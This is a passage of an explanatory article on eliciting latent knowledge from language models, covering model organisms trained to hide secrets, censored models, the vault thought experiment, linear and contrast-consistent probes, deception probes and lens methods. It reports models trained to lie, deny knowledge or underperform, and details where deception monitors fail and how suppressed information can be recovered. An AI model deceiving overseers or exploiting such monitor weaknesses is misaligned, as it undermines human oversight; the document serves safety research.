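# Eliciting latent knowledge from AI systems, and why the same methods can recover suppressed information

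## Knowledge a model holds but does not state

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI system to report the information it holds, including what its ordinary output leaves out. Most current work concerns large language models, which companies train first to predict text and then to answer questions. Such a model can hold a fact and rely on it without ever stating it. Safety researchers want to find such facts because a model's output may mislead users without showing any sign of it. They build readouts, tools that turn a model's internal activity into statements about what it contains. Developers also train models to withhold information that is dangerous, private or politically forbidden, and a readout built to detect deceptive output may recover that information too.

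Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built a small example of the problem. They further trained two versions of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on questions people ask about themselves. The answers always suited a female user in one version and a male user in the other. For a question about daily iron intake, the training answer was 18 mg for the "female" version and 8 mg for the "male" version. They also trained both versions to say they don't know the user's gender, so when a user asks the finished model "what's my gender?", it replies that it has no information about that.

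Following a question through the model shows where the gender can sit. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token, partly from that token's own list and partly from the lists of earlier tokens, and adds it to the token's list. If h(n) is the list after layer n and u(n) is that layer's update, then h(n) = h(n−1) + u(n). The list for one token at one layer is an activation, and the running total that the layers read from and add to is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, and repeats the process with that token added to the end of the text.

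In a model of this size, an activation holds thousands of numbers, enough to encode facts about the user as well as guesses about the next word. If the user's gender changes the answer about iron, the activations must carry some trace of it. Cywiński and colleagues start from this premise, and for the gender model they read activations at the twenty-third layer on first-person pronouns such as "my", where they expected the model to represent the user.

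Training stores what a model learns in its weights, the fixed numbers that define its layers, while the model computes activations only for the text it is processing. A model may not need a piece of information to refuse a direct question about it, and then that information may not appear in the activations at all.

### What "knows" means here

A workable test is that a model knows something if the information changes its other behaviour, or if it comes out under other conditions. The gender model meets the first condition. Cywiński and colleagues gave it 400 two-choice questions whose right answer depends on the user's gender. The original Gemma scored near the 50% expected from guessing, while the further-trained versions did about as well as the original did when the prompt stated the gender.

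Some censored models seem to hold facts they often deny. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies the Chinese Qwen3 models, which often refuse, deflect or state falsehoods when asked about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. When asked the same question several times, however, they sometimes answer correctly. The researchers scored answers to 90 questions against more than 1,500 specific facts, such as the use of the Goddess of Democracy as a symbol of remembrance, which a model is unlikely to guess by luck. They favored questions that drew both true and false answers, so the results can't be used to estimate how often these models hold the facts they deny.

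The test misses knowledge that the model never states. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define knowledge in a way that can capture some of it. They collect right and wrong answers to a question and rate them all with a scoring method. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that method, is the fraction of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. External methods may use only the model's output probabilities, while internal methods may use its activations. The internal method in this study was a simple classifier that the researchers trained on other questions. Across three models and about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or who a person's spouse is, the internal score beat the best external one by 40% on average, though the gap ranged from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked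 the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts.

Nobody trained these models to hide who wrote which books, so knowledge can go unstated without being deliberately hidden. The classifier had not seen the tested facts, but it had learned what a right answer tends to look like inside the model, so it is debatable how much of the resulting knowledge belongs to the model rather than the classifier.

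The opposite difficulty is that a network can contain information the model doesn't use. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers extracted many kinds of information from activations, including sentence length and syntactic categories. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers still need to consider carefully what follows from finding information in a network. Sentence length, for example, may be recoverable from activations even if the model never uses it, so recovering it is not enough to show knowledge by the test above.

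The test also does not show whether a model has beliefs in any deeper sense. Philosophers divide roughly into those who tie belief to inner representations and those who tie it to dispositions to behave, and no theory is generally accepted. The looser test is enough for most of what follows.

### The guarded vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine a vault that guards a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's many sensors and mechanisms in ways too complicated for the owner to follow. The system's core is a predictor that uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to a human judge.

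Some of those actions will look good because they tamper with the camera or swap the diamond for a fake. The predicted footage is then perfect even though the diamond is gone. But the predictor could hardly have got the footage right without taking the tampering into account, so its computation must contain information about the tampering.

The natural remedy is to train a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so they train the reporter on easy cases, perhaps ones where a weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They then hope its answers will remain truthful in harder cases.

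Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator checks whether any point inside the vault contains the diamond. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

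The direct translator answers from the predictor's internal state, while the human simulator answers as a person would from what the human judge can see. The judge labelled every training case correctly, so both reporters match every label and have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They differ only where tampering would fool a person, in which case the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". The training data contain no such cases because nobody could have labelled them correctly. If labellers are sometimes fooled, though, the human simulator matches their mistaken labels and the direct translator is penalized for being right.

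Christiano and colleagues tried several fixes and found a counterexample to each. In one, a person operates the vault, tampers with it in ways other people would miss, and labels the footage from inside knowledge. These labels would rule out a reporter that copies a casual observer, but not one that copies an extremely thorough observer, who would still miss an attack that exploits physics no human understands. Another fix is to penalise complicated reporters, on the thought that translating between the predictor's concepts and a human's should be simpler than simulating a whole human. This fails if the predictor is so large and alien that the translation is more complicated than the simulation.

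A proposal fails this standard if there is a single conceivable case in which it would not work. The argument shows that the labels give no reason to expect training to produce the direct translator, but it does not show that ordinary training would produce the human simulator. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since turned the argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the most probable answer under the system's own model of the world. A football referee who believes a mistaken linesman and rules accordingly is honest but not truthful. A fact is "latent" if it is hidden from whoever is asking, whether or not the system observes it directly.

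Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method may return a system that predicts the evaluator's verdicts instead of an honest one, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. This applies when the evaluator would make mistakes in other circumstances and the method has no preference among systems that perform equally well. In their example, an engineer labels code as correct or faulty and gets every training label right. A system trained on those labels may learn to spot faulty code, or it may learn to spot code that this engineer would call faulty, and the difference appears only when a bug is too subtle for the engineer. They also prove that if the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and the mistakes follow a pattern that the system can learn, every fully capable system comes out dishonest.

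*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reports a toy version of that last case in a real model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right, under a reward given partly for agreeing with wrong answers. After ordinary training, it approved 47.9% of the wrong sums, about as many as before. In another condition, the training prompts stated how easily swayed the evaluator was, and the test prompts described a strict one. Approval of wrong sums fell to 21.6% on average, although the model kept agreeing with them in three of the nine runs. The model could presumably add single digits all along, and its answers changed with the evaluator it was told to expect.

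The theorem rules out certainty, but a method might still produce honest systems most of the time. The theorem applies only to training that depends on behaviour alone. A method that uses the activations could in principle distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator even when their answers are identical. This is the main theoretical reason for building readouts.

### Suppression and removal

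A developer who tries to stop a model from giving out some piece of information may suppress the information or remove it. Suppression stops the model from stating information it still holds, while removal means that no method can recover the information from the model. In either case, users see only that the model doesn't provide it.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, examined the difference in a network small enough to trace by hand. It compresses sixteen input features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. The researchers trained it to stop reporting one feature, B, and then measured how often the output for B was higher on an input that contained B than on one that did not. The suppressed network scored 0.505, where chance is 0.5. When they restored one number to its old value, the constant that the network adds before the output's threshold, the score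 rose to 0.815. The suppressed network had still carried the signal for B, just below the level at which the output switches on. The recovery was partial. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

In that experiment, the researchers had frozen the stage that compresses the inputs. When they let training change that stage as well, restoring the constant had no effect, and the score of a linear probe, which reads a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, fell to 0.511. More flexible readouts could still detect traces of features weakened in this way, so the low score does not show that the information was completely removed.

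Language models are much larger than the system in the experiment, and the experiment does not show that suppression works by the same mechanism in them. Even so, a language model's failure to state information is poor evidence that the information has been removed, and so is one failed attempt to read it out. Information has been removed only if no method can recover it, so one successful recovery disproves removal, while repeated failures can support it but not prove it.

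### Who wants the information withheld

Models come to withhold knowledge in four main ways. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, such as those for help with weapons. Political censorship teaches it to refuse, deflect or state falsehoods on subjects that a government restricts. In secret-keeping fine-tuning, researchers train a model to use a particular fact but deny having it, as with the gender model. They do this mostly to produce model organisms, which have a known flaw or secret and so can be used to score detection methods. Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model, which the other three do not aim to do.

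The term "unwanted information" is useful for describing what these procedures target if it means information that a particular party wants a model to keep from a particular audience. Because information is only unwanted by somebody, each use of the term needs to name that party. It may be the developer, the user, a state or the public.

Users, companies and governments would nearly all agree that a model should withhold instructions for making a pathogen, but they soon disagree about other information. A user may want a model to keep their medical history from strangers but still admit that it has the history. A company may want a model to hide the company's instructions from the users they affect. The Chinese state does not want a model to state the facts about Tiananmen, though many of the people who ask want to know them. When Casademunt and colleagues get a censored model to state those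 facts, they count it as a gain in honesty. A censor would presumably count the same output as a leak, and the technical properties of a readout can't settle which of them is right.

Research on readouts contains three views of what they can do. The first is that they can recover withheld knowledge. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), for example, describes a tool that often recovers a secret word or the user's gender from the residual stream alone. The second is that any method that recovers withheld knowledge can also recover information that developers have suppressed for good reason, and Barez and colleagues accordingly list malicious exploitation among the risks of studying model internals. The third is that readouts may reveal less than they seem to. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) supports this suspicion with readout models that could no longer detect particular concepts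 after further training.

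## The view that a model's knowledge can be read from its activations, and the linear probe

The case for reading a model's knowledge from its activations starts from the premise of the gender experiment, that any fact that shapes an answer must leave a trace there. This applies to false answers as well as true ones. Suppose a model gets all of a thousand yes-or-no questions wrong. Guessing would get about half right, so the model must be working out the right answers, or something equivalent, to avoid them.

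The fact should also be fairly easy to read, because a layer takes its input from the residual stream by multiplying the numbers there by fixed weights and adding up the results, and a researcher can do the same. This part of the argument is weaker because layers also apply non-linear steps, and a fact might become usable only after them. Still, there is evidence for it. Harris and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2023 in which activations predicted whether a claim was true even when the model's text was misleading, and they conclude that knowledge is often present before a model reliably expresses it.

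### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe scores an activation by a weighted sum of its numbers plus a constant. The score is s = w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fitted many such probes in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*.

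To collect labelled data for a linear probe, researchers run the model on statements they know to be true or false, such as "23 + 45 = 68", save the activation of the last token at one layer, and label it 1 for true or 0 for false. Mallen and colleagues used up to 4,000 examples to fit the probe and 1,000 to test it.

A fitting program then looks for the weights that give the correct labels the highest probability. When an activation has more entries than there are examples, many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly, including some that rely on coincidences in the sample. Researchers therefore add a penalty, usually proportional to the sum of the squared weights, to favor smaller weights. A cruder method skips the fitting and sets w to the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones.

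Researchers must also choose which layer to probe. Early layers may not represent the answer yet, while late layers are preparing the next word. To compare layers, researchers usually measure the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true example higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and anything below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank the examples backwards. Mallen and colleagues took the earliest layer whose lead over guessing was at least 95% of the best layer's lead. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, its lead is 0.40, so the first layer to reach 0.88 is chosen.

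Finally, the researchers test the probe on examples that were not in its training data. A high score means that the labels can be predicted from the activations, but this can happen for more than one reason.

### Control tasks

A probe may compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the model. For example, an activation that only records the text "23 + 45 = 68" contains everything needed to check the sum, so a sufficiently powerful probe could learn to add and classify the equation correctly even if the model had never checked it.

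Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They were probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags and kept that tag fixed across sentences. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

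A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network was barely more accurate on the real tags, and it could memorise most of the random tags. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer to ten units, its accuracy on the real tags was still 97.2% and its selectivity rose to 16.6. These results are a good reason to prefer simple probes, although even the linear probe memorised many of the random tags.

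Selectivity is harder to interpret than it seems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights instead of a trained one. If the control task measured only the probe's ability to memorise, changing the model should have made no difference, so it must also measure how easily a word's identity can be read from the activations. Barez and colleagues conclude only that, when selectivity is low, nobody can tell whether the probe used relevant structure or something spurious.

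Researchers now design controls for the particular shortcut they suspect a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer. Success rates vary with the position in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. The control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model.

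A control of this kind rules out only the shortcuts that somebody thought to test for. A probe trained to detect truth could pass it and still be detecting what people would believe, because people supplied the labels. This is the same problem as the human simulator in the vault example, and it led some researchers to look for methods that don't use labels.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, started from the idea that truth is logically consistent, so a statement and its negation can't both be true. They reasoned that few other features of a text should have this property, so a probe trained to satisfy it might find truth without labels showing which statements are true.

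The method uses two texts for each yes-or-no question, one that answers yes (x+) and one that answers no (x−), such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two is true, and the method doesn't need labels showing which.

The activations for the two texts also differ simply because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". Burns and colleagues removed this difference by normalisation, subtracting the average activation of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text's activation and doing the same for the "no" texts. The two groups then have the same average, so the last word no longer separates them.

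A linear probe turns the normalised activations into two probabilities, p(x+) and p(x−). If these are probabilities of truth, they should add up to 1, and the squared error is [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]². A probe that always answers 0.5 would satisfy this condition perfectly while saying nothing useful. A second term, min(p(x+), p(x−))², therefore penalises the probe unless it gives at least one of the two texts a probability near zero. The loss for a pair is the sum:

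L = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

| p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | (0 − 1)² = 1 | 0² = 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | (1 − 1)² = 0 | 0² = 0 | 0 |

Training minimises the average loss over all pairs. To answer a question, the method averages p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), which gives 0.85 in the first row, and answers yes if the result is above 0.5. A probe that gives 1 to every true text and 0 to every false one has zero loss, but so does a probe that does the reverse, so the loss doesn't determine which output means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation was more accurate on the test set.

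Burns and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search on six models and ten datasets, and left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on most of those datasets. The method averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to induce further mistakes. Most models' accuracy held up, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result from a single model was an early sign that a probe's accuracy could hold steady while the model's output got worse.

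A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss has little to do with truth. Let h be 1 if a question has some yes-or-no property, such as mentioning an animal, and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h has a consistency term of [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. Its confidence term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. A probe for any such property therefore has a loss of 0, the lowest possible.

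This proves that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues then showed that training often finds them. They took film reviews, which a probe should sort into positive and negative, and randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the other half. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy on the reviews fell to the 50% expected from guessing. Many of the contrast-consistent probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by whether they ended in "Banana" or "Shed".

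Reviews in real datasets don't end in "Banana", so the researchers next added a more natural sentence, in which a character called Alice calls the review positive or negative, again at random. The probes learned Alice's opinion. In another version, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts correctly except when they were about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies, although she had expressed no opinion on those texts. The probes differed only in their random starting weights.

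The consistency condition may have had little effect. A simpler method, which ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most, gave answers that agreed with those of contrast-consistent search more often than the two methods' accuracies would predict. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods without labels to have the same problem, because models need to represent people's beliefs to predict what those people write, and a person's beliefs can be just as consistent as the truth.

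They admit that the probe in the Alice experiment might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice in the prompt. Either way, it did not find the right answer. Probes trained with labels worked well in all of the experiments, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews, but nothing in the methods without labels favored it over other features.

### Quirky models

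Mallen and colleagues built models to test whether probes can identify the correct answer when the model's output is wrong. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of twelve sets of questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a systematic mistake if it contains "Bob". On addition problems, for instance, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. When the question is whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the model's answer under "Bob" depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word like "not" or "never".

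The main experiment fits a probe on Alice's questions and applies it to Bob's. The output on Bob's questions is wrong, so a probe that tracks the output will be wrong too, while a probe that tracks the model's knowledge will still be right. Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the two a probe recovers:

share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained and tested on Alice's correct answers. The best method, which used labelled pairs like those of Burns and colleagues, recovered 89% of the gap between the two.

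In a harder test, the probes were fitted only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and then applied to the hardest quarter of Bob's. This mimics the situation of an auditor who can check simple answers but has to trust the probe on the rest. The best method scored about 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and so recovered 75% of the gap between them. Larger and more capable models tended to give better results.

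The results for individual tasks support the view more strongly than the average does. Bob's rule for addition depends on the correct sum, so the model has to compute that sum to produce his wrong answer. His rule for implication only requires checking for a negation word. Yet on the harder test, the best method recovered 86% of the gap for implication, slightly more than the 81% for addition. These models evidently kept computing the right answer even when Bob's rule didn't require it.

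Mallen and colleagues simultaneously trained each model to answer as Alice and as Bob, so the correct answers stayed in regular use. A model that had learned only to give wrong answers might not preserve the truth as well. The choice of layer also mattered. Probes at middle layers mostly followed the truth, but some at later layers followed the model's output, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart using the easy questions on which they had fitted the probes.

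Contrast-consistent search did moderately well, recovering 54% of the gap in the harder test, and it rarely switched to following the model's output. The share fell to 15% when Mallen and colleagues fitted it on all the questions, although being able to do so is supposed to be the advantage of a method that needs no labels.

### Why the view depends on transfer

Probes are mainly useful for cases that people can't check, but like the reporter in the vault example, they have to learn from easy cases that people can check. In those easy cases, the truth usually coincides with several other things, including what the model is about to say and what the prompt asks for. A probe that detects one of these instead of the truth can still be highly accurate on held-out examples of the same kind. The view therefore needs probes that transfer, meaning that they stay accurate in situations unlike the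 ones used to fit them.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolates the problem in a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret, either 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. After training by reward, a version of Gemma 2 9B lied to the rival every time. Jayabahu fitted a probe for the secret using only conversations with the ally. On conversations with the rival, it scored an AUROC of 0.006, which means it ranked the two values almost always in reverse. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

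With an ally, the secret and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe for one gets exactly the same labels as a probe for the other. With a rival, they are always opposite, so a probe that scores 0.006 as a detector of the secret scores 0.994 as a detector of the answer the game calls for. Nothing in the fitting data determined which of the two the probe would detect, so the low score doesn't show that the model had hidden or erased the truth.

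Jayabahu's second finding is more worrying for anyone who relies on validation scores. Two probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored perfectly on new conversations with the ally. On the same conversations with the rival, one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080. The probes differed only in the wording of the system prompt on which Jayabahu had fitted them.

The better probe for Gemma had labelled examples of the model lying and about twice as much data, advantages an auditor wouldn't have. The prompt also states the secret, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the input rather than a conclusion the model reached. The experiment still shows that a probe's failure on new cases is poor evidence that the information is missing. Models could represent what they know even if most probes fail to transfer, but then nobody could use that fact to detect lies.

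### Deception probes

Most recent work has this practical aim. A deception probe predicts whether a model's reply is dishonest. It is often trained on pairs of texts, with the model following an honest instruction in one and a deceptive instruction in the other. Early results were very good. Jayabahu cites a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose probes reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on strategic deception that was absent from their training data. Casademunt and colleagues found that probes trained on unrelated true and false statements can also detect false answers from censored Qwen models.

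Later tests have been less encouraging. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes five probes trained on instruction pairs. Three of them had an AUROC of 1.000 on new examples of the same kind, but the best reached only 0.722 on two unfamiliar datasets combined. Nearly all of that loss came from the role-play dataset, where the deception lay in the content of the reply and the best score was 0.706. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on the other dataset, where, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive replies had identical words and only the system prompt differed. This suggests that the probes rely more on the system prompt than on deception in the reply. An earlier probe scored 0.964 on role-play with a much larger model, so model size may also be part of the reason.

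*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how probes fail, using Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models and some specially trained versions of them. In the benchmark's hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. The benchmark's standard probe scored 0.12 on these lies for Llama 3.3 70B, meaning it generally rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A similar probe at the model's middle layer was good at ranking lies as more deceptive than honest replies, but it flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold.

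Al Zami and colleagues tried to do better by having the models play honest and deceptive characters and using the difference between the average activations as a probe. This transferred better than ordinary probes on three of the four models. For denials of knowledge, though, it mostly responded to the wording. Nearly all the lies in that dataset are worded like "I do not know", so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using the model's activations. When the researchers compared only lies and honest denials with the same words, the role-play probes mostly did no better than random directions.

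Other detectors have picked up on even less relevant features, such as which model wrote the text. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, 2026) examined detectors that use embeddings, numerical summaries of a model's text, to find models that underperform on purpose. The detectors caught 89% of cases when the honest and dishonest texts came from different models, but only 2% when they came from the same one.

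More powerful detectors have the same weakness as linear probes, which suggests that the probes' simplicity isn't the cause. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained whole language models to say whether they had lied. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but on other types it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75. More varied training data didn't help. A detector trained on models that deny being able to draw with text characters worked well on models that deliberately play bad chess, perhaps because both involve a claim of inability. But detectors trained on factual lies didn't generalize to role-play.

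How well a probe detects lying also depends on how the model came to lie. In *Did you lie?* (June 2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving compared models prompted to lie with models that had learned to lie through further training. Across 31 open models prompted to lie, detection was generally better in the more capable ones. Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to conceal something, and checked that each one's written reasoning referred to what its answers denied. On these models, the accuracy of their own probe fell to 0.65, and a probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design scored 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Their own probe worked well when they only prompted a model to hide the user's gender, so the further training itself seems to have caused the drop.

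This is discouraging for anyone trying to catch a model that learned deception during training, the case that most worries safety researchers. But some of the probes' apparent failures may be due to flawed tests. A reply is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, and Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence of such a belief in most existing models trained to lie. A probe that finds no lie in these models could be right. Showing that it is wrong requires independent evidence of what the model believes, which is roughly what the probe was supposed to provide. Hopkins and colleagues had a similar problem with their labels, about a quarter of which changed when a stronger model reviewed them.

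A probe that ranks replies well may still be of limited use as an alarm. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified reports by AI agents. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the cases. At 1%, it caught 18.9%, and a system that handles a million harmless turns a day would still produce 10,000 false alarms daily. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest answers, and none caught half of the lies on any model. The *AgentDecept* probe also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts from a different model, Gemini, so it can show that a transcript looks deceptive to GLM-4.7-Flash but not what Gemini knew.

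The researchers' most direct test of the view used no examples of lying. They had an AI assistant, Claude Opus, write 60 questions whose answers a large model knows and 60 whose answers nobody could know, such as unrecorded details of real places. After every question, they inserted the same denial of knowledge as the model's reply. They used the average difference in activations between the two sets as a probe for whether a model knows an answer it denies knowing. The two sets also differed in style, but a second probe built from more closely matched questions met all 11 criteria the researchers had set in advance.

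The original knowledge probe distinguished lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third. On models trained to conceal the user's gender, it did slightly better than random directions with Llama and failed with Mistral. A model may represent knowledge of a factual answer differently from knowledge of a user's gender. If so, an auditor would need a separate probe for each kind of secret, and would have to suspect the secret before building one.

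## Methods that turn activations into words

An auditor can use other readouts without first suspecting a particular secret. The simplest return a list of words, while the most expressive produce several paragraphs about a single activation.

### The logit lens and the J-lens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, reuses the model's own last step. After its final layer, a model normalises the activation, which mostly means scaling it to a standard size. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, a table with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies these steps to an activation h from a middle layer, where W is the unembedding matrix:

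lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, −3), which normalisation scales to (1, −1), and the vocabulary has three tokens. If the rows of the matrix are (2, −1) for "gold", (1, 0) for "moon" and (−1, −1) for "the", the scores are 3, 1 and 0. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so "gold" gets 84%, "moon" 11% and "the" 4%. If the model then writes "the", the lens has revealed a word that was prominent in the middle of the model but did not appear in the output.

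The logit lens works because the final activation is the intermediate activation h plus the updates from all the remaining layers. The lens omits those updates, which does little harm near the end of the model. In earlier layers, information may be in a form that later layers have yet to convert, and the lens tends to return meaningless words.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a correction called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A small change to h alters the final activation directly and also by altering the later updates. A Jacobian is a matrix that records the combined effect. The entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final activation for each unit of change in the j-th number of h. The researchers computed such matrices at many positions in a thousand prompts, covering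 effects on the same token and on all later tokens, and averaged them into a single matrix J for each layer. The formula becomes:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

If J is the identity matrix, which leaves h as it is, this is the logit lens again.

In any one prompt, a concept's effect on the output depends on how the concept is used in it. Averaging over many prompts leaves the concept's general tendency to make the model produce a certain word, now or later. The J-lens therefore lists words that the model is ready to produce, whether or not it is about to produce them.

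In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top word in the J-lens was "orange" over a range of layers, and it changed to the rest of "crookedly" only in the last layers. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens gave "arithmetic" in early layers, then "nine", then "seven". The copied sentence contained none of these words.

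Interventions suggest that the model uses what the lens finds. The researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, and "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer. When they replaced the soccer component of the activations with an equal amount of the rugby component, the model answered "Rugby".

But the J-lens captures only a small part of an activation. The researchers rebuilt activations from a few of the lens's word directions, usually no more than 25, which never accounted for more than 10% of the variance, the amount by which activations differ from their average. This small part has a large influence on what the model can report. The researchers split the representations of many concepts into a part the lens could express, typically 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They rescaled the two parts to equal size and used each to replace one concept with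 another, as they had with soccer and rugby. The lens part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the J-lens readout. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in the past tense and asked for the next word, it continued in the past tense, but "past" never appeared among the lens's top words. The word did appear when they asked when the events in the passage took place. By the earlier test, which counts information as known if it changes behaviour, the model knew the tense in both cases. So the absence of a word from the readout is weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

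The lens is also noisy in roughly the first third of the model, and it can identify only concepts that fit in a single token. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (October 2026) describes an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts a layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each, and largely discards the clusters that give poor readouts. In Anthropic's tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

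### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, replaces the vocabulary with a dictionary that it learns from the activations themselves. Each entry is a feature with a direction in activation space, and there are usually many more features than numbers in an activation. The SAE has to represent every activation using only a few features.

The encoder computes the strength of each feature i as

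f(i) = max(0, e(i)·h + c(i))

where e(i) is a list of weights and c(i) is a constant. Apart from setting negative scores to zero, this is the formula for a linear probe, but here nobody has chosen what the probe should detect. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the features' directions d(i), each multiplied by its strength, and a constant b:

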